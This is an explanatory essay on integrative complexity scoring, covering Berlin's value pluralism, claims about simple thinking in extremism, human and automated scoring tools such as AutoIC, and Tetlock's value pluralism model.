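# Integrative complexity, value pluralism and simple thinking in extremism

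## What is integrative complexity, and what are value pluralism and value monism?

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for the structure of the reasoning in a text. It measures how many sides of an issue the writer or speaker recognises and whether he or she connects them, regardless of which side the text favours. Psychologists have scored speeches, letters, court opinions and the statements of violent groups. Some of this work concerns political extremists, whom many people expect to reason more simply than others do. That expectation comes partly from the philosophical argument that people who recognise one supreme goal find cruelty easier to justify.

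Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. One resident writes: "We need the charge. Traffic is polluting the air, and nobody who cares about this city could oppose it." Another writes: "The charge would clean the air. It would also take money from night-shift workers who have no bus home, and they have a fair complaint. The more night buses the city runs, the higher the charge can go before it becomes unfair to those workers."

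The first resident recognises only one consideration. The second recognises two. This is differentiation, which means seeing more than one dimension of an issue, or more than one legitimate view of it. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) requires that a passage treat at least two of the alternatives as legitimate, so a writer who mentions the other side only to mock it has not differentiated. The second resident's last sentence adds integration, which means stating how the recognised dimensions or views are connected. Here the connection is a trade-off that shifts with the bus service, but it could also be a synthesis of two views or a wider principle that covers both. Without that last sentence the second resident would still differentiate. Integration requires differentiation, since otherwise there would be nothing to connect.

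### From a personality trait to a passing state

The integrative complexity score grew out of a personality test. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, trace it to George Kelly's personal construct theory of 1955, in which people interpret events through their own categories, and then to the conceptual systems theory that Harvey, Hunt and Schroder published in 1961. Harvey, Hunt and Schroder held that a child normally passes through four stages of increasing complexity, that different kinds of child-rearing foster each stage, and that some people never reach the fourth. Their stages mixed how people think with what they believe. In 1967 Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuous scale. They paid less attention to childhood and more to how a person's complexity relates to the task at hand.

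Researchers placed people on the scale using a short writing exercise, the Paragraph Completion Test. *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) describes the procedure, in which subjects received an opening such as "When I am criticized" or "Rules", finished the sentence and added at least one more, and trained coders scored the result. Subjects took the test in a classroom or laboratory, where their answers had few consequences for them.

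In 1976 Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and his co-author Rank used the 1–7 scale to score revolutionary leaders from documents that had not been written for a test. In 1977 Suedfeld and his student Philip Tetlock studied what leaders said during international crises. Tetlock then applied the method to the United States Senate (1983) and to British members of Parliament (1984). By the early 1990s, researchers had scored figures from Cromwell to Gorbachev.

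Archives let researchers study how a person's complexity changes over time. A classroom test measures a person once, whereas a politician's papers provide many dated measurements, and these varied. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (Suedfeld, 2010) therefore distinguishes a trait from a state. Conceptual complexity is the trait, the level at which a person customarily works across situations and years, and integrative complexity is the state, the level that the same person reaches on one topic at one time.

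Suedfeld and colleagues report that the integrative complexity of Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, was high for most of his adult life but fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army shrank and ran short of supplies. Once he had decided to surrender, it rose higher than before and stayed there until he died. Saddam Hussein's level also rose and fell as his invasion of Kuwait succeeded, came under threat and collapsed. Suedfeld and colleagues regard Lee's record as effective confirmation that complexity has both a trait and a state component. But one general's record is limited evidence for that claim, and Lee may also have had different things to write about in a losing campaign than in peacetime.

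In Suedfeld's cognitive manager model, people ration their mental effort. How complexly they think about a problem depends on its importance and urgency, the other problems competing for their time, and their own resources. Alternatively, the stable trait may be a person's skill at matching complexity to the occasion. Simulations with business executives supported that idea, though as of 2003 nobody had tested it on archival material. Either way, time pressure, fatigue and threat affect the score, which matters a great deal for the study of extremism. If a hunted group writes a communiqué in a week and it scores low, the cause may be the pressure of being hunted.

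### What the score leaves out

*Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, the web page of Suedfeld's laboratory at UBC, describes a measure of the structure of thoughts "while ignoring the contents". A third resident who wrote "The charge is theft, and no honest person could back it" would therefore score the same as the first, who wanted the charge. Older measures of thinking style take content into account. Researchers studying authoritarianism, for instance, look for particular attitudes, such as moralistic punitiveness and hostility toward minorities.

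Integrative complexity is scored without regard to a statement's content or truth. A doctor who writes that smoking causes lung cancer and that everybody should therefore stop is right, but would score low for offering only one consideration. A tobacco company's lawyer could score higher with a false argument that weighs the evidence of harm against the "remaining uncertainties" and explains how each bears on the other.

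Integrative complexity doesn't measure moral worth either, as the debate over American slavery shows. Tetlock and colleagues point out that before the Civil War, simple reasoners were over-represented among both the extreme opponents and the extreme defenders of slavery. Complex reasoners clustered in the centre, among politicians whom few readers today would side with. These politicians wanted a compromise that would preserve the Union, avoid war and let slavery continue in many states.

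Some psychologists have nevertheless ranked complexity above simplicity. Tetlock and colleagues quote McAdams, who wrote in 1990 that complexity is simply superior, and they note that the score correlates moderately with measures of moral development such as Lawrence Kohlberg's. This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because Kohlberg's highest stages require a person to take other people's perspectives and recognise trade-offs among principles, so the two measures partly measure the same thing. Tetlock himself thinks either style can serve a person well or badly, depending on the problem. When his team compared the complexity scores of 131 business students with personality measures, the complex students described themselves as more open and creative, while the observers who assessed them found them narcissistic and somewhat antagonistic.

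Integrative complexity is related to intelligence but distinct from it. Suedfeld and colleagues describe the correlation in early work as moderate, varying by sample and by IQ test. Among university students, they describe the correlations with verbal ability, fluid intelligence and several other mental abilities as only modest. Students differ less in ability than the public does, which tends to shrink any correlation, so the link may be stronger in the whole population. Even then, an intelligent writer could still score 1 for complexity.

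### Berlin on the one and the many

The definition of the integrative complexity score does not refer to values. The concern with values comes from political philosophy, above all from Isaiah Berlin, who gave his inaugural lecture as a professor of political theory at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, in 1958. The editor of the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page on the lecture calls it the most discussed and most contested of Berlin's texts.

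The closing pages of Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* defend pluralism on the ground that "human goals are many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry". Two values are commensurable when a single scale can measure both. If liberty and equality are not, nobody can settle a conflict between them by calculation. Somebody has to give up part of one for the sake of the other, and the loss is real even when the choice is right. Berlin ridiculed the alternative as a view on which a slide rule could make moral decisions. Value pluralism in this sense is the theory that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. The phrase also describes the state of a person who holds values in that way. Value pluralism does not mean that any value is as good as any other. Berlin thought that the central human values were nearly universal, and that this was why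 conflicts between them were painful.

Value monism is the opposite view, that one value explains the worth of everything else. A strict hedonist, for example, thinks liberty is good only so far as it brings pleasure. Someone whose choices all serve one value is a monist in practice, whatever theory they profess. Berlin's criticism of "faith in a single criterion" also covered people who honour many values but believe that these must all fit together in the end. He cited Condorcet's claim that nature binds truth, happiness and virtue by an indissoluble chain. A monist of this kind can sincerely list a dozen values but denies that they ever truly clash.

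Berlin blamed this belief, more than any other, for political slaughter. Berlin (2014) gives the plainest version of the reasoning, in a 1994 address for the University of Toronto that the *New York Review of Books* later printed. The premise is that each of the central questions of human life has one true answer, which somebody can discover, so a perfect society is within reach. Whoever thinks he knows the way there must also think that "no price can be too high to pay" for it, and that anyone who resists is stupid or malevolent. Such a believer (Berlin's example was Lenin) will try persuasion, then restrictive laws, then coercion and, if nothing else works, terror.

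He rejects the premise. Complete liberty is incompatible with complete equality, because wolves at liberty eat the sheep. Justice does not fully agree with mercy, nor knowledge with happiness. No society could have all of these in full, so none could justify unlimited sacrifice. Societies have to bargain instead, "so much liberty for so much equality", which is very close to what the second resident did with the night buses.

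In Berlin's argument that monism leads to coercion, certainty seems to matter at least as much as monism. In hurried notes for a friend in 1981, he located the harm in the belief that one is in *sole possession* of the truth, and that those who disagree are "not merely mistaken, but wicked or mad". Someone who believes there is one right answer but doubts that he has found it gets no licence from that belief to coerce anyone. Nor can the belief in one answer be sufficient for bloodshed. Berlin attributed it to the great Athenian philosophers and the thinkers of the Renaissance, most of whom killed nobody, yet he wrote that the search for a single ideal "invariably leads to coercion". He admitted that he was no historian, and he granted that fear, greed and love of power had played their part. A more defensible version would be that certainty about one supreme goal removes a reason for restraint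 that other people still have. Scholars still argue over the distinction between monism and pluralism, which Steinmetz calls controversial in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Reformation*.

### Extremity, violence and three different claims

Berlin's tyrants were far from the political centre and also killed people on a vast scale, and everyday talk of "extremists" often doesn't separate the two. Ideological extremity is distance from the centre, whether or not the person endorses violence. Violent extremism is support for violence, or its use, in the service of an ideology. A pacifist who wants to abolish every army is ideologically extreme but not violent. The members of Parliament whom Tetlock studied included people on the far left and right of their parties, but they had entered Parliament by standing for election, so findings about them may not hold for violent extremists.

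Calling extremists "simple" can mean that they hold few values, that they reason simply, or that they write simply. Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the other two.

There is good reason to expect few values and simple reasoning to go together. Suedfeld and colleagues explain that a person with two important values that cannot both be maximised has to look for a compromise, while a person who must advance only one does not. Tetlock built his value pluralism model, a psychological theory of when people reason complexly, on this idea. But people can settle a conflict of values without thinking more complexly, and a strict monist can reason in great detail. A utilitarian, for whom only well-being counts, could trace the effects of the driving charge on lungs, wages and sleep and then bring them all under that one principle. Suedfeld and colleagues count a higher-order concept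 that covers several dimensions as a mark of integration, so a text that reasons this way could score high even though it rests on a single value.

Simple writing also does not always reflect simple reasoning, and scorers see only the words. Suedfeld and colleagues argue that inferring thought from words is reasonable, since thinking underlies communication and what people say or write reflects "some important aspects" of how they think. But a recruiter may deliberate over a campaign for months and then publish a slogan, and a minister may read out a subtle speech that an aide wrote. Suedfeld and colleagues cite a 1983 comparison in which Canadian prime ministers' prepared and spontaneous speeches did not differ in average complexity, and they suggest that leaders reject important drafts that do not match their own level. Prime ministers can choose their speechwriters, though, so the result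 is weak evidence about an anonymous propaganda office. Written accounts also tend to score higher than transcribed speech, and planned texts higher than hurried ones. A researcher who compared a militant's video message with a moderate's essay could therefore find a gap in scores between two people whose thinking is equally complex.

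## How is a text scored, and how reliable are the scores?

Human scorers read one paragraph at a time. Suedfeld and colleagues describe the usual routine for archives, in which researchers decide in advance how many paragraphs they need from each source and period. One of them picks that many at random from the books or newspapers, copies them and deletes, as far as possible, whatever would identify the writer. Other researchers then score the copies without knowing who wrote them. The samples can be small. In a study of counselling for people who wanted to quit smoking, coders scored five paragraphs from each session, or 1,100 of 6,906 in total.

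Deleting the writer's name disguises a prime minister's paragraph on interest rates better than a paragraph calling for holy war, whose message the scorer may also detest. Suedfeld and colleagues concede that a scorer's reaction to the ideas may influence the score, as may knowledge of the period. As a check, they recommend analysing the content of the same material alongside its complexity. Translation appears to be less of a problem. They report that an expert translation receives much the same score as the original, which helps researchers who study groups that publish in Arabic.

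The scorer then decides whether a paragraph is scorable. Plain narrative, quotations from other people and clichés give no evidence of how the writer reasons, so scorers pass over them. Very little evaluation is needed to make a paragraph scorable. In the University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, Suedfeld's laboratory explains the scores of 80 practice paragraphs. One is almost entirely an account of events involving a pope, and it gets a 1 instead of being unscorable only because the writer mentions his "graciousness" and "friendly statements".

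### One argument at four levels

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (2009) by Baker-Brown and colleagues, which Cambridge University Press first printed in 1992, defines levels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and treats 2, 4 and 6 as transitions between them. Suppose four people write to a newspaper about whether the government should ban a political party whose members have attacked immigrants.

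> "We must ban this party. Its thugs beat people in the street and its leaders want to abolish elections. Nobody has given one good argument for letting it carry on."

This letter scores 1, which means no differentiation and no integration. The writer gives two reasons, but both support the same opinion, and Suedfeld's laboratory doesn't count a list of reasons for one opinion as differentiation. The letter's last sentence also rules out every other view.

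> "A ban would protect the people the party's thugs attack. It would also leave 200,000 law-abiding voters without a party, and they have a right to one."

This letter scores 3. The writer judges the ban on two distinct dimensions, safety and representation, and accepts both, but doesn't connect them. Adding more unconnected dimensions would not raise the score.

> "A ban would protect the people the party's thugs attack, but it would leave 200,000 law-abiding voters without a party. How far we must trade safety against representation depends on who organises the violence. If a few branches do, we can close them and the voters keep their party. The more the leadership directs the violence, the less closing branches would protect anybody."

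This text scores 5 because the writer states how the dimensions interact. According to the manual, a writer can reach level 5 by recognising a trade-off or a conflict of goals, pointing out what two dimensions have in common, placing two concepts in a wider category, or explaining how several causes affect each other.

> "Democracies limit political freedom so that everyone can keep using it. That is why safety and representation conflict over this party, and why the right balance between them shifts. While the police can still convict the attackers one by one, a total ban would destroy more freedom than it saved, and closing the violent branches is enough. Once the party can frighten witnesses and keep its opponents from voting, a ban gives a usable vote to more people than it takes one from. But this reasoning holds only if judges are independent. Where the government controls the courts,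 a ban mostly protects the government, and we can no longer decide by weighing safety against representation."

A score of 7 requires a general principle that explains the particular interactions. In this letter, the principle is that limits on freedom exist to preserve freedom. It explains the trade-off, and the writer says where the trade-off should no longer guide decisions. Trained scorers might still argue for a 6, the score for a principle that is present but not fully worked out.

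Level 7 is rare. Of the laboratory's 80 practice paragraphs, 54 score 3 or below, two score 6 and none scores 7. In the early sentence-completion tests, most scores usually fell between 1 and 2, and Suedfeld and colleagues eventually recommended giving people up to ten minutes for each answer.

Transitional levels, such as 2 and 4, cause most of the difficulty in scoring. A paragraph scores 2 if the writer qualifies an opinion without naming a second consideration. In one practice paragraph, the phrase "among other things" was enough for a 2, because it showed that the writer knew of other methods. A paragraph scores 4 if it implies a connection between considerations but doesn't state it.

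Beginners often see differentiation where there is none. A writer who says that certain people act from loneliness and not from warm-heartedness mentions two motives but dismisses one. A writer who reports that a serious incident became more serious has only described a sequence of events. The laboratory also gives no credit for integration when one thing affects another but is not affected in return. It isn't wholly consistent about this. It gives a 4 to a paragraph in which infatuation brings despair to everyone who feels it because people can't tell lasting love from a brief infatuation, and that is also a one-way effect.

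Level 3 can be easier to reach than the definition suggests. One practice paragraph is dismissive almost throughout, but it scores a 3 because it calls a situation both "hopeless" and "highly explosive", which the laboratory counts as two differentiated opinions. Another scores a 3 for wishing that a man may be happy and also be a blessing to his country. Neither writer gives any weight to an opponent or faces a choice between two values, so a 3 is weak evidence that someone has done either.

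### Opposing views and developed views

Researchers who want to know which kind of complexity a writer has shown divide the score in two. Dialectical complexity comes from giving weight to opposing views. The letter that scored 5 is dialectical, since its writer accepts that supporters and opponents of the ban are both protecting something worth having. Elaborative complexity comes from developing a single view in several connected ways, as in this letter:

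> "We must ban this party. A ban would cut off the public money that pays its organisers, and branches without organisers could not plan attacks. With fewer attacks, witnesses would dare to testify again. The convictions that followed would make organisers harder to recruit, so each effect would strengthen the others."

This writer wants exactly what the writer of the first letter wants and concedes nothing. But the paragraph distinguishes several effects and explains how they reinforce one another. The laboratory's scorers would probably treat this as mutual influence and give it about a 5. Such a paragraph can be hard to tell from a plain list of reasons. The laboratory gives a 4 to one paragraph that looks like a list, because its scorers judged that each item is developed and distinct and that together they produce something new.

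This division matters for the study of extremism because the overall score alone doesn't distinguish an ideologue with a detailed theory of history from a moderate who has listened to the other side.

### How far scorers agree

The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* is a self-training guide for scorers. Trainees read the manual, score one practice set at a time, compare their answers with the official ones and then take a standard test. To pass, they need a reliability of at least .85 with a qualified scorer. Those who fail can study more sets and take a second test. In research, the same minimum applies to reliability between independent scorers of the same material. The laboratory also ran live workshops, and Suedfeld and colleagues say training takes up to two weeks.

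Suedfeld and colleagues accept trainees who reach either 85 per cent agreement or a correlation of .85 with an expert. A trainee who scored every paragraph exactly one point above the expert would have a perfect correlation but no agreement. Correlation also depends on how varied the paragraphs are. The standard test has 30 paragraphs spread across all seven levels, ten of them above 3. A set of militant communiqués may contain hardly anything above 2, so the same small disagreements would produce a lower correlation. Researchers therefore still need to check agreement on the texts in their study, even when the scorers are certified.

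People outside Suedfeld's circle can reach the standard. Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning*, trained three coders at the University of Mannheim on online comments about religion and secularism. In a pretest on 100 comments, the coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two coders then read each of 4,800 comments and settled their differences by discussion.

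Even experts disagree about some paragraphs. The laboratory lists one as "4 or 5" because scorers differ over whether the writer states or only hints at a connection between his life and his brother's. Another was scored 3 for years, until participants in a May 2000 workshop decided that its final sentence hinted at a wider scheme. It is now listed as "3 or 4". Scorers have to interpret what a writer implies to some extent, but the laboratory advises them not to read too much into the text.

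People's scores are more consistent from one test to the next when the topics are similar. When people took the sentence-completion test twice on topics from the same area of life, such as relations with authority, their two scores correlated in the .80s and .90s. When the topics came from different areas, the correlations fell to between the .40s and the .70s. These lower correlations need not mean poor measurement, since the score is supposed to vary with the situation. But they do mean that a leader's score on religious questions is a poor guide to his score on economic ones, and that researchers have to compare groups on similar topics.

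### Averages and text length

Researchers usually average the paragraph scores for each person or period, but an average doesn't show how much the scores vary. Suppose two militants each average 2 over six paragraphs. One scores 2 every time, hedging but never naming a second consideration. The other scores 1 three times and 3 three times, so he recognises two legitimate dimensions in half of his paragraphs and only one in the rest.

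Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, object to treating the scores as quantities. The seven levels have an order, but nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. Moving from 2 to 3 takes clearer differentiation, whereas moving from 3 to 4 takes the beginnings of integration. The objection is sound, but it doesn't make averages useless. A large gap between two groups would remain under most ways of spacing the levels. A gap of a few tenths might arise only because one group uses "perhaps" more often. Researchers could guard against this by reporting how many paragraphs fall at each level.

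The length of a text may also affect its score. Suedfeld and colleagues saw no sign that paragraph length affected results in archival studies, and they describe the score's correlation with the number of words as significant but small. But Dobbrick and colleagues found that longer comments tended to score markedly higher, and they removed word count from their computer models for that reason. The two findings may be compatible, because paragraphs from books are all long enough to state a trade-off, while many online comments are not. A researcher who compares one group's social media posts with another group's essays would be measuring length as well as complexity.

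### AutoIC, a scorer that counts phrases

Scoring a large archive by hand can take months. A team that included the psychologist Lucian Conway therefore built a program called Automated Integrative Complexity (AutoIC) and published it in 2014. AutoIC also estimates dialectical and elaborative complexity separately. The University of Montana's web page for the program, *Automated Integrative Complexity*, offers it free for academic research.

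The developers began by having expert scorers examine every word or phrase that might go with complex or simple writing, and used lists of synonyms to find more. This produced a dictionary of more than 3,500 roots and phrases. One root can match several words, so "complex" also covers "complexity" and "complexly". The entries fall into 13 categories, which are worth different numbers of points depending on how likely a phrase is to signal complexity. "On the other hand" is worth two points, because people rarely use it without drawing a distinction. "Apart from" deserves fewer, since it can signal a distinction but also appears in sentences like "I do not wish to be apart from you".

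AutoIC divides a document into paragraphs of equal size and gives each a base score of 1. Differentiation phrases add points, up to a score of 3. Integration phrases, such as "proportional to" and "integrated with", can raise the score further, but they count only if differentiation phrases have already brought it to 3. AutoIC then averages the paragraph scores.

A reader can apply these rules by hand. The passage "A ban would protect immigrants. On the other hand, it would silence voters who have broken no law." starts at 1, and "on the other hand" adds 2, for a score of 3. A human scorer would also give it a 3. Repeating "on the other hand" in three more sentences would leave the score at 3. Adding the sentence "The harm to voters is proportional to the party's support" can raise the score, because "proportional to" is an integration phrase. If that phrase carried one point, the passage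 would score 4. Without "on the other hand", "proportional to" would add nothing and the passage would score 1.

AutoIC also gives two points and a score of 3 to "He wore a glove on one hand and a ring on the other hand", which a human scorer would call pure description. It can also miss complexity when a writer weighs two considerations without using any of the listed phrases. Suedfeld and colleagues explain that the manual lists such phrases too, but only as flags to alert the scorer, and that a flag is neither necessary nor sufficient for a particular score. AutoIC calculates the score from the phrases themselves, so its accuracy depends on how often they correctly indicate complexity.

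### Testing AutoIC

AutoIC's developers ran most of the tests. They compared it with human scorers on more than 1,300 paragraphs from nine sets of texts, and the average correlation was .46 by paragraph and .82 by document. On texts not used to build the program, the paragraph correlation was .41. In later comparisons, the correlation was between .46 and .53 by paragraph, and .70 by document for the smoking sessions. AutoIC reached an alpha of .72 on the standard test for human trainees, which is too low to qualify a person as a scorer.

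A correlation of .46 means that AutoIC accounts for about a fifth of the variation in human scores of single paragraphs. For whole documents, the correlation of .82 means it accounts for about two thirds. The correlation is higher for documents because averaging cancels many of the errors on single paragraphs. AutoIC is therefore reasonable for comparing hundreds of speeches by two parties but poor for judging a person from a single post.

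Other word-counting programs do worse than AutoIC. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which is widely used, sorts words into psychological categories. Some researchers have used its measure of analytic thinking to measure integrative complexity, but AutoIC's developers found that it correlated at only .14 with expert scores. Dobbrick and colleagues independently tested a different LIWC measure, a formula first used on Swiss parliamentary debates. It adds up seven categories, including long words and words such as "maybe" and "because", and subtracts three, including words of exclusion such as "but" and "without". On their 4,800 comments, it correlated with the human scores at -.07 in English and .01 in German.

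Dobbrick and colleagues also found that the formula's ten word categories contain most of the information needed to predict human scores, but that the formula combines them wrongly. When they used linear regression to fit the weights to the human scores, the English model gave exclusion words the largest positive weight and long words a small negative one, the reverse of the formula's signs. The positive weight on exclusion words makes sense, because "but" often introduces a second consideration. New weights alone raised the correlation only to .30 in English and .22 in German. A random forest using the same ten categories reached .68 in English and .67 in German. It averages many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the text, so the effect of one category can depend on the others. Dobbrick and colleagues did not test AutoIC, which already gives its phrases unequal weights.

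AutoIC's developers also checked whether the program ranked texts in a sensible order. Fourteen works of philosophy, from Plato's *Republic* to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, averaged 2.60. American presidents' State of the Union speeches averaged 2.10, and more than 37,000 essays by ordinary people about their beliefs averaged 1.96. The order is right, but this was an easy test because philosophers also write longer sentences and use rarer words than presidents do, so a crude measure of reading difficulty might well have passed it. Human coders who sampled State of the Union speeches gave them an average of 1.78, so researchers shouldn't compare AutoIC averages directly with human ones.

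Reproducing the results of earlier studies is a harder test for AutoIC. In the smoking study, human coders had found that sessions with clients who later quit were less complex than sessions with clients who tried and failed, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. AutoIC found a gap of 0.77 on the same paragraphs and 0.39 on the complete sessions. Human coders had also found that presidents' State of the Union speeches became simpler over a first term, by about a third of a standard deviation, and that the pattern differed between presidents who won re-election and those who lost. AutoIC found a decline of 0.06, close to zero, and no sign of the difference between winners and losers. AutoIC's developers accept that the program may miss something that people notice, but they add that the original result may have been a fluke of scoring a few paragraphs per speech. It would take more hand scoring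 to tell which explanation is right.

### Two programs, two tests

In 2019, the main published alternative to AutoIC was V+POStags, which Robertson and colleagues built at the University of Edinburgh and Nokia Bell Labs. It takes vocabulary and part-of-speech tags as input. The tags are labels such as "adjective" or "past-tense verb". They argued that a measure of structure should take grammar into account as well as words. They trained a set of decision trees on 639 texts scored by people, then tried it on the 30 paragraphs of the standard test.

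V+POStags put 16 of the 30 paragraphs at the correct level and AutoIC 13. Robertson and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of a program's assignments to a level that are right with the share of that level's paragraphs it finds. They give F1 for V+POStags as .462 in one place and .49 in another, against .40 for AutoIC. The three-paragraph lead depends partly on their decision to round AutoIC's decimal scores down, so that 3.9 became 3. AutoIC did better on average squared error, which penalises large misses, at 1.33 against 1.80. Neither program correctly scored any of the five paragraphs that belong at levels 5 to 7.

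AutoIC's developers replied with their own test. Assuming that Donald Trump speaks more simply than most politicians, they compared each of his three 2016 debates against Hillary Clinton with 51 long extracts from the philosophers. AutoIC scored the philosopher higher in all 153 comparisons, while V+POStags did so in only 51.

The second figure is weaker evidence against V+POStags than it appears, because it rests on only three comparisons. V+POStags gives whole numbers, and it gave every philosophical extract a 3. Each debate therefore scored below either all 51 extracts or none of them, and ties counted as failures. A result of 51 out of 153 means that one debate scored below 3 and two did not. This does show a real fault, since a program that can't distinguish Kant from a television debate is of little use on such texts. But each program did better in the test that its own developers had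 designed, and no neutral party had compared the two on a large set of hand-scored paragraphs.

### Machine learning and language models

Both camps agreed that a better scorer would need more hand-scored text. AutoIC's developers first tried a simple form of machine learning but abandoned it because word patterns that worked on one set of texts failed on the next. Dobbrick and colleagues had far more hand-scored text, and scores from models trained on the full text of their comments correlated with human scores at .73 in English and .72 in German. The training and test comments came from the same pool, which was about religion. Dobbrick and colleagues insist that a scorer be checked again against human coders before it is used on a new kind of text.

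In 2024 a team working on English and Chinese texts used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to write extra training examples for a separate neural network that did the scoring. The network's ranking of English texts correlated at .62 with the human ranking. It did better on elaborative complexity (.60) than on dialectical complexity (.51). The overall correlation fell to .31 when the network scored Chinese texts without any Chinese training examples, and adding a small number of them raised it to .73.

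A researcher can also give a language model the definitions and ask it for a score directly. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way on three tasks: finding reported speech in diaries, finding requests to clear up a misunderstanding in Reddit conversations, and grading the harm described in complaints to hospitals. Each task had 1,500 texts that people had already coded. The researchers used a third of them to draft and revise their instructions to the model and the rest for a final test. They concluded that GPT-4o could reproduce the human coding with high accuracy, provided that researchers checked how it interpreted their instructions and studied its mistakes.

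That result can't be assumed to hold for integrative complexity. Grading harm is the closest of the three tasks because it also uses ordered levels, but a complaint usually states the harm outright. A complexity scorer must decide whether a writer mentions an opposing view out of respect or to ridicule it, and whether a connection is stated or only hinted at. Human experts disagree about those cases. GPT-4's performance also varied widely in earlier tests that the 2025 paper cites, with F1 ranging from .059 to .969 depending on the data and the concept. Newer models may do much better, but a high score on another category would not show that they can score integrative complexity.

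Suedfeld's laboratory put its practice paragraphs, the correct scores and the standard test on the University of British Columbia's *Welcome to the Complexity Materials Download Page*, which has been public since at least 2004. These are the obvious material for testing a language model, but the model may have seen them in training and could be repeating the scores. A fair trial would use newly scored paragraphs that have never been online, including enough above level 4, where V+POStags and AutoIC both failed. It would also report agreement on dialectical and elaborative complexity separately, since a model could be good at spotting a well-developed argument and bad at detecting whether the writer has taken an opponent seriously.

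## Does holding several important values make people reason in more complex ways?

According to Tetlock's value pluralism model, people reason most complexly when an issue creates a conflict between two values that they consider important and nearly equal. The number of values a person holds matters only indirectly, since someone with many values can still write a one-sided paragraph about an issue that involves only one of them. Tetlock first used the idea to explain differences between politicians and restated it for individuals in 1986. In 1996 he and two colleagues revised it to allow for audiences and for values that people refuse to weigh at all.

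### Why a conflict of values should make people think harder

In *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, Tetlock (1984) combined two older theories. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had argued that the main twentieth-century ideologies differ in the importance they give to freedom and equality. Democratic socialists value both highly, laissez-faire capitalists only freedom, communists only equality, and fascists neither. Drawing on the psychologist Robert Abelson's work on how people resolve inconsistencies among their beliefs, Tetlock assumed that they choose the method that takes the least effort.

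Freedom often conflicts with equality, especially in economic policy. Tetlock quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who pointed out that a really egalitarian society would have to make people take whichever jobs did most to raise the incomes of the poorest, and so limit everyone else's liberty. A voter who cares far more about equality than about freedom can deal with this conflict with little effort. He can deny that freedom matters ("choosing your job is a luxury for the rich") or bolster the case for equality ("nothing is more urgent than feeding people").

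A voter who cares about freedom and equality almost equally can't easily believe either claim. He has to distinguish what the policy does to freedom from what it does to equality (differentiation), and then perhaps find a rule for when one should give way to the other (integration). On this account, people reason in complex ways because simpler ways of resolving the conflict have failed.

In 1984 Tetlock used the value pluralism model to explain why moderate socialists reasoned in the most complex ways among the British MPs he studied. He took each group's values from Rokeach's analysis. The 1986 version is about individuals. It assumes that political beliefs grow out of a few core values, that people find it unpleasant (and politicians find it embarrassing) to admit that those values clash, and that people therefore avoid the conflict in a simple way when they can. Whether they can depends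 on how they rank the two values that the issue involves. Each issue involves a different pair of values, so a person could reason complexly about taxes and simply about policing.

### The model as a regression

To test the model, researchers need each person to rank a set of values and write a paragraph on an issue where two of those values conflict. Rokeach's survey provides the ranking by asking respondents to order 18 goals, such as freedom, equality, a world at peace and a comfortable life, by their importance as guiding principles in their own lives.

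The prediction then takes this form:

> complexity = a + b × importance + c × closeness + d × (importance × closeness) + error

Each value can be scored as 19 minus its rank, so the top value gets 18 and the bottom value gets 1. Importance is the average score of the two conflicting values. Closeness is 17 minus the difference between their ranks, so a pair of neighbouring values gets 16 and the pair of top and bottom values gets 0. Other ways of scoring the ranks would also work.

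The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The baseline is a. The effect of importance when closeness is zero is b, and the effect of closeness when importance is zero is c. The interaction, d, is how much the effect of closeness grows with each extra point of importance. Without it, closeness would raise complexity by the same amount whether a person hardly cared about the two values or cherished them. The error covers everything else, including verbal skill, mood and disagreement between scorers.

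Suppose a researcher asks three people whether the government should abolish private schools, which sets parents' freedom against equality between children.

| Person | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality | Importance | Closeness | Importance × closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2nd | 3rd | 16.5 | 16 | 264 |
| Ben | 2nd | 17th | 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| Carla | 16th | 17th | 2.5 | 16 | 40 |

Anna should reason in the most complex way. She has the highest importance and the highest product, and nobody scores higher on closeness, so her predicted score is the highest as long as none of b, c and d is negative and at least one of b and d is positive. If only c were positive, she would tie with Carla. If only the interaction mattered, with a baseline of 1 and a d of 0.005, the predicted scores would be about 2.3 for Anna, 1.1 for Ben and 1.2 for Carla.

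Anna might write that parents should be free to pay for a school, that this leaves other children behind, and that the case for limiting private schools gets stronger as they attract more good teachers. Ben might write only that the state has no business telling parents where to send their children. Carla might write that she doesn't much mind.

The model doesn't determine whether Ben or Carla should score higher. Carla's predicted score minus Ben's is −7b + 14c + 21d, so she scores higher only if b is smaller than 2c + 3d. Tetlock's theory doesn't predict which of them should score higher either. He argued only that people who value just one of the two values highly, or neither, feel less pressure to reason complexly. Ben feels less pressure because he has an easy answer, and Carla because she has little reason to look for one.

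The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite explored this difference in 1998 using two broader values, harmony and security. She called people who endorsed both values dualists and people who endorsed neither relativists. The two groups took similar positions on policy, but relativists were the most likely to agree that "it depends on the situation", and they were more likely than dualists to think people should vote in their own interest. A scorer would probably give a bare "it depends" a 2, so Carla might score higher than Ben only because she hasn't made up her mind.

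### What a ranking leaves out

The average importance of two values limits how far apart they can be ranked. Two values with an average rank of 2.5 can be at most three places apart (1st and 4th), while two with an average rank of 9.5 can be seventeen places apart. A regression therefore has to estimate the effect of closeness in rank among very important values from gaps of one, two or three places, and gaps that small may partly reflect a respondent's indecision on the day.

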